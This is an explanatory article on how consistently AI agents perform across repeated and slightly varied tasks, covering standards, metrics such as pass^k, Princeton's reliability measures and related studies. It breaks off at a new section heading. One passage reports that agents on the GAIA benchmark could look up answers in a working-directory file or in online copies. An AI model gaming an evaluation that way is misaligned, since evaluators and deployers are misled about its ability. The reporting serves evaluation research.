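# Reliability of AI systems across comparable tasks: why deployment depends on it, and why erratic failures are hard to mitigate

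## What does reliability across comparable tasks mean, and why does accuracy not settle it?

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under ordinary conditions. Engineers have measured it for decades in aircraft, nuclear reactors and railway signals. It is a newer subject in artificial intelligence (AI), where most published figures concern accuracy, the share of test tasks a system gets right. A system can have high accuracy and still fail on a task almost identical to one it has just solved. Anyone deploying such a system, for example to approve refunds or review computer code, needs to know how often it fails and on which tasks.

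The systems discussed here are mostly large language models and agents. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer a written request, called a prompt. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems, so that it can act as well as answer.

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and developers usually report it as accuracy. Reliability is how dependably the system performs at that level across repeats, small changes and ordinary operating conditions. Comparable tasks are tasks that a competent person would treat as the same job at about the same difficulty. Versions of such a task, called variants, differ in wording, format, irrelevant detail or particular values. An employer who has watched a clerk refund $40 for a lamp can reasonably assume that the clerk can also refund $45 for a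 kettle, but that kind of inference is unsafe with AI systems. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of language models, one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but in current AI it does not.

### Definitions in the standards

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. An item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" under given conditions and for a set length of time. The chapter defines accuracy and robustness as separate properties. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, and robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. NIST is revising the framework. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial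 intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), as the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes it, defines reliability more briefly as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a specification for statistically assessing the reliability of AI systems exists as a working draft.

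NIST's definition depends mostly on "as required" and on the given conditions, and both are hard to specify for a language model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The classical notion assumes that someone can specify what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will meet, and what range of conditions the guarantee covers. But an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, which leaves it unclear whether it failed. It may encounter any web page or any sentence a customer types, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate. And the conditions drift as the surrounding software changes. As a working substitute, the paper measures four things about an agent: whether it behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it withstands small disturbances, whether its confidence indicates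 when it will fail, and how much harm its failures do. Reliability in this sense includes much of what NIST calls robustness.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep more of the classical requirements. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures only capability. They differ from Rabanser and colleagues mainly on timing, since Rabanser and colleagues also want the formal requirements eventually. The stricter standard already looks feasible for a narrow job such as handling refunds under a written policy, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it today for a general assistant that will take any request.

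### A ladder of minor variations

Some variants sit closer together than others. The following kinds run roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

1. Identical repeat. An airline's agent gets the same refund question five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice.
2. Rewording. An agent books the right flight for a customer who wants to leave on "Friday morning" and searches the wrong date for a colleague who writes "Friday AM".
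3. Reformatting. The order number, the date and the amount reach the agent as a three-line list instead of a sentence.
4. Irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis with or without the remark about size. A solver that subtracts the five gets 185.
5. Changed values. Oliver picks 47 kiwis on Friday and 61 on Saturday, and the rest of the problem stays as it was.
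6. Changed tool or data format. A flight database that used to return the departure first now returns the carrier first, and it writes "Jan 15, 2025" where it used to write "2025-01-15".

Rabanser and colleagues made up the examples of the repeat, the Friday booking and the database to explain their measures. The kiwi problem is a real test item, which The Yale Review takes from a study by researchers at Apple. They found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions than on the originals.

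When a task is repeated unchanged, the two attempts are clearly comparable. When the task is changed, deciding whether the versions are comparable takes judgement. Changing 44 kiwis to 47 in an arithmetic problem leaves it equally hard, but changing 44 to 44,871 makes the sum harder for a person too, and a careless rewording can drop a condition that the answer depended on. A failure on a changed version is therefore weaker evidence of unreliability than a failure on an exact repeat, unless somebody has checked that the changed version is as easy as the original.

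### Systematic deficits and erratic failures

A systematic deficit is a failure that recurs on a class of tasks a person can describe, such as refunds in a foreign currency or documents with handwriting, so anyone who knows the class can predict it. A failure is erratic when nothing that the deployer (the organisation using the system) can observe about the task predicts it. The distinction depends more on what the deployer knows than on how the system works. Every failure of a language model has causes, and an engineer with full access might trace some of them, but a refund desk manager looking at two similar requests has no reason to trust one answer less than the other.

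Within erratic failures, run-to-run variation is a difference in outcome when a system receives the identical input again, as when the airline's agent approved the same refund three times out of five. Researchers measure it with metrics such as pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k runs of the same task. Variant-to-variant variation is a difference in outcome between near-equivalent inputs, and a system can have a lot of it without any run-to-run variation. For example, the booking agent might fail on "Friday AM" every time and succeed on "Friday morning" every time. A tester who checks for consistency by sending each request five times will see no variation and conclude that the agent is dependable, because the fault only shows up when the request is reworded.

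Rabanser and colleagues suggest a somewhat different division for future work, between transient errors, which a retry can correct, and persistent errors, which reflect systematic blind spots. The booking agent's error does not fit this division neatly. It is persistent, but nobody at the travel company can predict which bookings will go wrong until somebody notices that the abbreviation is to blame. The failure then stops being erratic and becomes a systematic deficit, probably one that is easy to fix. Whether a failure is erratic or systematic therefore depends on what the deployer has found out, so it matters a good deal how often there is a describable pattern to find.

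### Two refund agents, each right in 90% of cases

Suppose a retailer is choosing between two agents to decide refunds. Agent A fails on every refund in a foreign currency, which is 10% of the cases, and on nothing else. Agent B also fails on 10% of the cases, but nobody at the retailer can see any pattern in its failures. Both agents are 90% accurate.

Out of 1,000 cases, each agent gets 100 wrong. With agent A, the retailer sends the 100 foreign-currency cases to a person, and no errors remain. With agent B, it can also send 100 cases to a person, but it has to pick them at random. A random tenth of the cases contains on average a tenth of the errors, so the reviewer corrects 10 and the other 90 go through, which leaves an error rate of 9%. If the retailer reviews a share r of B's cases at random, the remaining error rate is 10% × (1 − r). To bring it down to 1%, the retailer has to review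 90% of the cases, and the agent then saves very little work.

| Share of cases sent to a person | Errors left with agent A (foreign-currency cases first) | Errors left with agent B (cases at random) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 1% |

This arithmetic assumes that the retailer knows A's class of failures and can see the currency before the agent acts. Otherwise it would have to review A's cases at random too, and A would be as hard to supervise as B. The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes, but this matters less. A reviewer who missed one wrong decision in twenty would leave 0.5% of decisions wrong with agent A and 9.05% with agent B.

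The example may understate how many of B's errors could be caught, because it assumes random review, which is a crude safeguard. Repeated runs, a second system or the agent's own stated confidence might identify some of the bad cases, though how many would have to be tested. B also has the advantage that last year's accuracy figure is a better guide to its performance than to A's. If foreign customers grew to 30% of the retailer's business, A's accuracy would fall to 70% and the human reviewer would have three times the work, though still no errors would get through. B's accuracy would stay at 90%, because its failures are unrelated to currency.

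Rabanser and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms, between two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks and one that fails on a different subset each run. Only the first allows targeted debugging and safe deployment with guardrails. They also argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability. A system that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that agents remain far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder tests as the systems improve.

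The objection has a little more merit than that, because higher accuracy helps a great deal even well short of 100%. If agent B were 99% accurate, its error rate would be 1% with no review. At 90% accuracy, the retailer has to review nine in ten of B's cases to reach the same rate. But higher accuracy doesn't help the retailer find the ten wrong decisions that remain in every thousand, and if one of them can do serious damage, ten may be too many.

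How much this matters also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before accepting it, so a bad one is a nuisance. When an unattended agent pays out a refund, nobody checks it first. Rabanser and colleagues therefore judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

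The retailer knows where agent A's failures lie but not where agent B's do. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out formally what such knowledge is worth. He places all tasks along a line. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points and interpolates between them. Its uncertainty about a task, measured as a variance σ², is the distance to the nearest known point on the left times the distance to the nearest one on the right, divided by the length of the gap between them. This variance is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a wide gap, and its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. A user who relies on the AI for a task gains 1 − σ²/q, where q is larger when the stakes are low or checking is easy. A user who declines gains nothing. Someone who cannot see σ² has to use the tool for every task or for none,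 and should use it only if the average variance over their tasks is below q. Someone who can see σ² uses the tool only where σ² is below q, and so benefits even from a tool that the first user is right to refuse.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge on pylons, half of whose spans are 2 metres long and half 8 metres. Long spans sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the average the walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates at most 6 metres should stay off, even though the engineer's average is within that limit. If the pylons are visible, the same walker can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. The two averages differ because the engineer counts each span once. Sampling tasks in the proportions in which users meet them would correct this difference, but the walker would still benefit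 from seeing the pylons.

### Jaggedness, and an index for it

The uneven profile of AI abilities relative to people's is usually called jaggedness. Gans cites two early uses. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in 2023 of a "jagged technological frontier", after a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of "jagged intelligence". The word has since acquired two meanings that are easily confused. Gans and The Yale Review use it for a local pattern, in which a system answers one question correctly and a very similar one incorrectly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues, uses it for strength in some domains alongside weakness in others, and proposes an index of it.

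The calculation starts from the model's score on each task. Subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues cap the z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks in the profile:

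J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − average z)² ]

A value of 0 means that the model is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task. A system can therefore be perfectly smooth even if it is much worse than people at everything.

Their worked example has two tasks, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), and two of Google's models.

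| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8%) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score and z-score | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: score and z-score | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores, so it is about 1.50 (half of 3.01) in one case and 0.91 (half of 1.82) in the other. The index fell because the newer model gained far more on the visual puzzles than on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues use the numbers to illustrate the method, and two benchmarks are too few to support a conclusion about either model.

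*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives a broader profile, though without this index. It estimates eight kinds of ability for several AI systems. Semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest, while action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was much the same across systems. This gives employers coarse knowledge of systematic deficits, so they can expect trouble in a planning-heavy job before they run any tests.

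Neither profile shows how performance varies across near-identical tasks, because each entry summarizes performance on many different items. In the refund example, suppose that human clerks average 95% on both domestic and foreign-currency refunds, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, and that the profile lists the two as separate tasks. Agent A scores 100% on domestic refunds, one standard deviation above the clerks, and 0% on foreign ones, nineteen below, which is capped at three. Its index is 2. Agent B scores 90% on both, one standard deviation below the clerks, and its index is 0. By this measure A is very jagged and B is perfectly smooth, although B is the agent whose errors the retailer cannot find. If the profile has a single entry for refunds instead, both agents score 90% on it.

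## How is consistency measured, and how consistent are current agents?

To find out how consistently agent B handles a single refund, the retailer has to submit that refund several times and count the successes, because the jaggedness index does not measure this.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

Researchers summarize such counts with two metrics that have similar names but measure very different things. The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits code generation, where a developer can generate ten candidate programs, run automatic tests on each and keep one that works. A customer-service agent's first answer goes to the customer, so there is no chance to choose among several. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs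 succeed. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

A tester has to estimate both from a limited number of runs. Suppose the tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. Raising the success rate c/n to the power k gives a figure for pass^k that is too high on average. The unbiased method looks at every possible group of k runs among the n and takes the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n:

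pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The airline's agent approved a refund in three of five runs. If approval was correct, its success rate was 0.6. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of the pairs, so pass^2 is 0.3, and at least one run succeeds in nine, so pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the success rate would instead give a pass^2 of 0.36.

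Agent A's result never varies for a given refund, so its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.90. If Agent B has a 10% chance of failing each time it handles any refund, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and its pass@8 is practically 1. If B instead fails every time on the same tenth of refunds, and nobody can see what those refunds have in common, its pass^8 is 0.90, the same as A's. A high pass^k therefore shows that an agent's results vary little from run to run, but it doesn't show that anyone can describe the failures that remain.

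The two versions of B are also the extremes for any agent. If the average success rate is p, pass^k must lie between p to the power k and p. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 60% for one run to 25% for eight. If every task had been equally hard for it, the eight-run figure would have been under 2%. So GPT-4o was dependable on perhaps a quarter of the tasks and inconsistent on many of the others. Some of the variation comes from differences in the input, because a language model plays the customer in τ-bench and words its messages differently each time.

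GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models still show the gap. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use in realistic software products. The best of its 11 models, Kimi-K3, succeeded at least once in three runs on 87.62% of tasks and all three times on 58.82%. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 29% of tasks. For GPT-5.5 the share was 25%. The benchmark requires exact changes to the product's data and gives no partial credit, so some failed runs may have been nearly correct, though they would still leave errors in a live database.

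Because pass^k also falls when an agent is less capable, *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides it by the single-run success rate. At k = 3, this ratio is 1 for agent A, 0.81 for the randomly failing version of B, and about 0.80 for Kimi-K3 (58.82 divided by its average of 73.79). The ratio still depends partly on capability. If all tasks are equally hard, it equals p^(k − 1), where p is the single-run success rate, so it rises with accuracy.

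### Princeton's twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure four dimensions of reliability beyond the number of successes: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They break these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

Consistency has four measures. Outcome consistency starts from p̂, the share of a task's runs that succeeded, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

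outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split 4–1 and 0.04 if they split 3–2, whether the majority passed or failed.

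Two more measures compare the agent's actions from run to run. Suppose a refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays in one run, and checks the policy, looks up the order and pays in another. The measure based on action frequencies is 1 because both runs contain the same mix of actions. The measure based on sequence counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other (two), divides by the length (three) and subtracts the result from 1, giving 0.33. Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and other resource use vary across runs. It divides the standard deviation of each by its average, takes the mean of these fractions, v, and converts it into the score e^(−v). An agent whose resource use typically varies by 20% around the average scores about 0.82.

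Each of the three robustness measures is accuracy under one kind of disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are tool faults (such as a timeout or server error), changes in data format or tool interface, and rewordings of the instruction.

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. They compute it by sorting the answers into bands of confidence, averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, and subtracting that average from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If agent B attaches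 90% confidence to every refund, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone choose which refunds to review. The Brier score combines both qualities by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and subtracting that average from 1. It is the only predictability measure used in the overall score.

Safety is measured by compliance, which is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule, and by the average severity of the violations that occurred. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the plain average of the other three dimensions. They treat safety as a separate constraint because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost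 nothing in an average.

### The experiment and its results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The protocol called for five runs of each task, five paraphrases of each instruction (written by GPT-4o in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations), and tool faults injected with probability 0.2. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the model allowed it. They note that a setting tuned for accuracy might produce more variation than they measured.

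Princeton publishes the results, averaged over both benchmarks, in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows the range of scores across the 15 agents and the scores of the most and least accurate agents.

| Measure | Range | Most accurate agent (80.0%) | Least accurate agent (16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
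| Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
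| Harm when a rule is broken (1 = none) | 0.39–0.88 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Overall reliability (safety excluded) | 0.69–0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Every agent varied more in the order of its actions than in the mix of actions it took. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents are fairly consistent in choosing the right kinds of action but inconsistent in planning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though their accuracy had improved faster than their reliability.

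Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the table scores 0.54 on discrimination, barely above chance. Sending its least confident answers to a reviewer would catch few more errors than sending answers chosen at random, even though the agent is reasonably well calibrated.

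The near-perfect scores for robustness to faults are probably due in part to a mild test. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the software that injects faults into 20% of calls also retries each faulty call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. The agent therefore has to deal with a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the disturbances they tested are a small part of what agents meet in practice.

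The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial errors, such as wrong charges or refunds. GPT-4o judged both compliance and harm, so these scores depend on how reliable it is.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 for reliability and 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench, against 0.79 and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does, though they add that the difficulty of the tasks or the protocol may also contribute.

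Faulty tests could produce some of this inconsistency, so the Princeton group compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy and calibration looked much better on the sound tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve. The group also found that agents on GAIA could get the answers from a file in the working directory or from copies of the benchmark online, and that a file path revealed the benchmark's name. They closed these routes for the final version. An agent that looks up the answer is likely to be both accurate and consistent, so the leaks would have made agents look better than they were.

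### The error in the preprint

The outcome consistencies of roughly 30% to 75% in the paper's preprint have been superseded because the formula behind them was wrong. Princeton explains the error on the tracker.

The group meant to divide the variance of a task's runs by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, p̂(1 − p̂), and subtract the ratio from 1. For the variance of the runs, it used the sample variance, which estimates a wider population's variance from a few observations. With K runs, the sample variance is larger than the observed variance by a factor of K/(K − 1). The observed variance of pass/fail results is always exactly p̂(1 − p̂), so with five runs the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Each of these tasks therefore scored −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task on which the agent succeeded four times out of five got the same score as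 one on which it succeeded two or three times.

The preprint's figure was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Princeton's older page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* still lists such values for 13 agents. They range from 0.31 to 0.77, and each is a multiple of 1/26, as expected from 26 tasks that each scored 0 or 1.

The corrected formula replaces the sample variance with the observed spread and divides it by a fixed 0.25, the largest variance at any success rate. Replacing the variance alone would have made the ratio exactly 1 for every mixed task, so all of them would still have scored 0. The fixed divisor gives a smooth scale, but it makes the score depend on the success rate, and the score is high whenever that rate is close to 0 or 1.

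### What a high score can conceal

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this formula. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. The agents in the middle of the accuracy range have the lowest outcome consistency, between 0.55 and 0.73.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* each give an agent's accuracy and outcome consistency. The paper describes five runs per task, but these percentages fit three. With 26 tasks, three runs each make 78 runs, and 62 successes give 79.5%. Five runs each make 130, and no whole number of successes gives that percentage. If there were three runs, the two published figures determine how many of the 26 tasks had mixed results and nearly determine the rest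 of the breakdown.

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks passed every time | Mixed | Failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the number of tasks that an airline could safely hand over rose by nearly half, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.034, which is the effect of a single task moving out of the mixed column. Turning a sure failure into a sure success adds nothing to this score, so the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is partly a result of how the group measures reliability. That choice is defensible because the group wanted a measure separate from capability, and the table supports them in one respect, since the number of unpredictable tasks hardly fell. But an airline choosing between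 the two models should also look at pass^k, and with only 26 tasks, it should not read much into a difference of one task.

The measured score also depends on the number of runs. If B fails at random on a tenth of its runs, its true outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. With few runs, the results are often unanimous by chance, which raises the expected score to 0.71 for five runs and 0.76 for three. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

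The robustness ratios have a different weakness. They compare two averages, so changes on individual tasks can cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording and 80 in a new wording, but ten successes have become failures and ten failures have become successes. The ratio is a perfect 1, although the outcome changed on 20 tasks. Claude 3 Haiku scores 1.00 for robustness to rewording on τ-bench, which shows only that its accuracy did not fall below the original 20.5%. A measure such as reliable@k, the share of tasks on which a system passes all k near-equivalent variants, avoids this problem because it scores each task separately.

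Accurate agents can get high Brier scores (higher is better here) even if their confidence doesn't distinguish one task from another. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and states 79.5% confidence on every task would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205, or 0.837. GPT-5.5 scores 0.844. GPT-5.2 scores 0.695, well below the 0.761 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy every time. Most of the apparent gain in predictability between the two models thus comes from higher accuracy and less overconfidence, though discrimination also improved, from 0.567 to 0.720.

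In an open review of the preprint on PREreview, the reviewer objects that the overall score's equal weights suit no particular deployment. A bank, for example, would care more about harmful errors than about variable running costs. The reviewer adds that correlated measures may count the same quality twice, and doubts whether self-reported confidence can identify an agent that is confidently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are a matter of choice and advise users to look at the measures relevant to their own application. That seems the only sensible way to use them, since Claude 3 Haiku has an overall score of 0.70 on τ-bench even though it fails four times out of five.

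### Estimating consistency with a margin of error

None of these scores comes with a test of whether a difference could be due to chance. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Consistency as a Testable Property*. They give an agent a task and several variants of it, then compare every pair of outputs with a similarity function from 0 to 1. For pass/fail results, the function is 1 if the two runs had the same result and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is a U-statistic, here an unbiased estimate of θ, the expected similarity of two outputs. Averaging over many tasks then gives an estimate with a standard error.

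When the same input is run repeatedly, Raj and colleagues' measure is closely related to Princeton's. Two runs that each succeed with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)², which corresponds to Princeton's measure. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore scores 0.5 on Raj and colleagues' scale and 0 on Princeton's, so readers need to convert one set of figures before comparing it with the other.

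The formal test is less useful than the estimate of θ. Its null hypothesis is that θ equals exactly 1, meaning the agent is never inconsistent. A single inconsistency refutes this, and no current agent would be expected to meet that standard. Raj and colleagues find statistically significant inconsistency when they make variants progressively stronger. A deployer would learn more by testing whether θ falls below some tolerable level, such as 0.95, which the same standard error would allow.

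Their method for comparing actions is more informative because it separates a real change of approach from ordinary run-to-run variation, which comparing two individual runs cannot do. They collect several runs on the original task and several on a variant, then measure the average similarity of runs within each group and between the groups. If the agent works the same way in both conditions, runs from different groups should be as similar as runs from the same group. The difference between within-group and between-group similarity is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

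Raj and colleagues applied these measures to two agents, GPT-5-mini running in the Codex framework and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, on tasks in software repair, data transformation and function calling. When they changed only the instructions, for example by paraphrasing or back-translating them, output consistency mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.90, or 0.50 to 0.80 on Princeton's scale. Changes to the working environment did more damage. In one test, the agent had to fetch a bug description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. The Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to 25% (with a large margin of error), and its output consistency fell to 0.605. It still used much the same mix of actions (similarity 0.93) but in a very different order (0.55).

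In the most extreme result, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to 0.1% when it had to write function calls in XML, a data format, instead of the more common JSON. Its XML had mismatched tags and missing brackets, while the identical calls succeeded in JSON. As with the booking agent and "Friday AM", the failures turn out to be systematic when inspected, and the deployer can avoid them by keeping to JSON. On the data tasks, both agents had low accuracy but a steady mix of actions, and Raj and colleagues conclude that they were often consistently wrong.

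Raj and colleagues also ask when in a run the differences occur, because an agent that explores in varying ways at the start and then settles down worries them less than one that diverges at the end. On one variant of the data tasks, with reordered column headers, the Codex agent's differences occurred about a fifth of the way through on average, and the Kimi-K2 agent's about halfway. They suggest steadier initial planning for agents that repair code and a check near the end for agents that transform data.

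### Disagreement between runs as a warning

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied tool-calling agents run repeatedly on identical inputs and found that 60% of the divergence between runs began in the first two steps. The details that agents passed to their tools were 28% less consistent with ambiguous instructions than with structured ones, a larger effect than the choice of model. Deployers can therefore remove some inconsistency by writing clearer tasks. Final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time even when agents called the same tools in the same order, which is a reason not to judge consistency by comparing text.

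Mehta asked whether such divergence predicts failure. He gave 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, to agents built on four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent could search, retrieve a document or give its answer. Each ran every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Over ten runs of the same question, an agent took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82–87% when the agent took at most two different sequences, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more.

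Another possible explanation is that hard questions cause both varied actions and wrong answers. Mehta tested this by estimating each question's difficulty from the average success of all four models. Among easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between variety and correctness was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and zero for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Difficulty therefore explains most of the association, and Mehta calls it the primary confound.

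This matters less to a deployer than to a scientist looking for causes, because a deployer who can't tell which questions are hard still benefits from a signal that tracks difficulty. Variation between runs detected failures with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. On a smaller set of questions for three of the models, its AUROC was 0.65–0.74, while that of the agents' own stated confidence was 0.48–0.55, about the same as guessing. Some failures that look erratic in a single run can therefore be partly predicted by running the agent several times.

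Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, to 87–88%, but the agents then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained only about 1 point, although it had shown the strongest link between varied actions and failure. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that commit an agent to the wrong path, so that the runs agree on a wrong answer. Such consistently wrong answers made up 61% of errors for Claude, the more consistent model, and 25% for Llama, so disagreement between runs revealed a smaller share of Claude's errors.

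The method also requires tasks that can be repeated without harm. Mehta's agents searched a fixed collection of documents, so one run could not affect the next. A refund agent run three times on the live system might pay the customer three times, so the retailer would need a copy of its database, or a way to hold back the payment, to compare the runs safely.

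## How much does performance change when a task is slightly altered?

To measure how much an agent's performance changes when a task is slightly altered, a tester has to write several versions of each task and check the answers to all of them. For example, different versions of a refund request might change the wording or ask for $45 instead of $40. Running the same request repeatedly doesn't show how the agent will handle these changes.

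### Ten versions of each instruction

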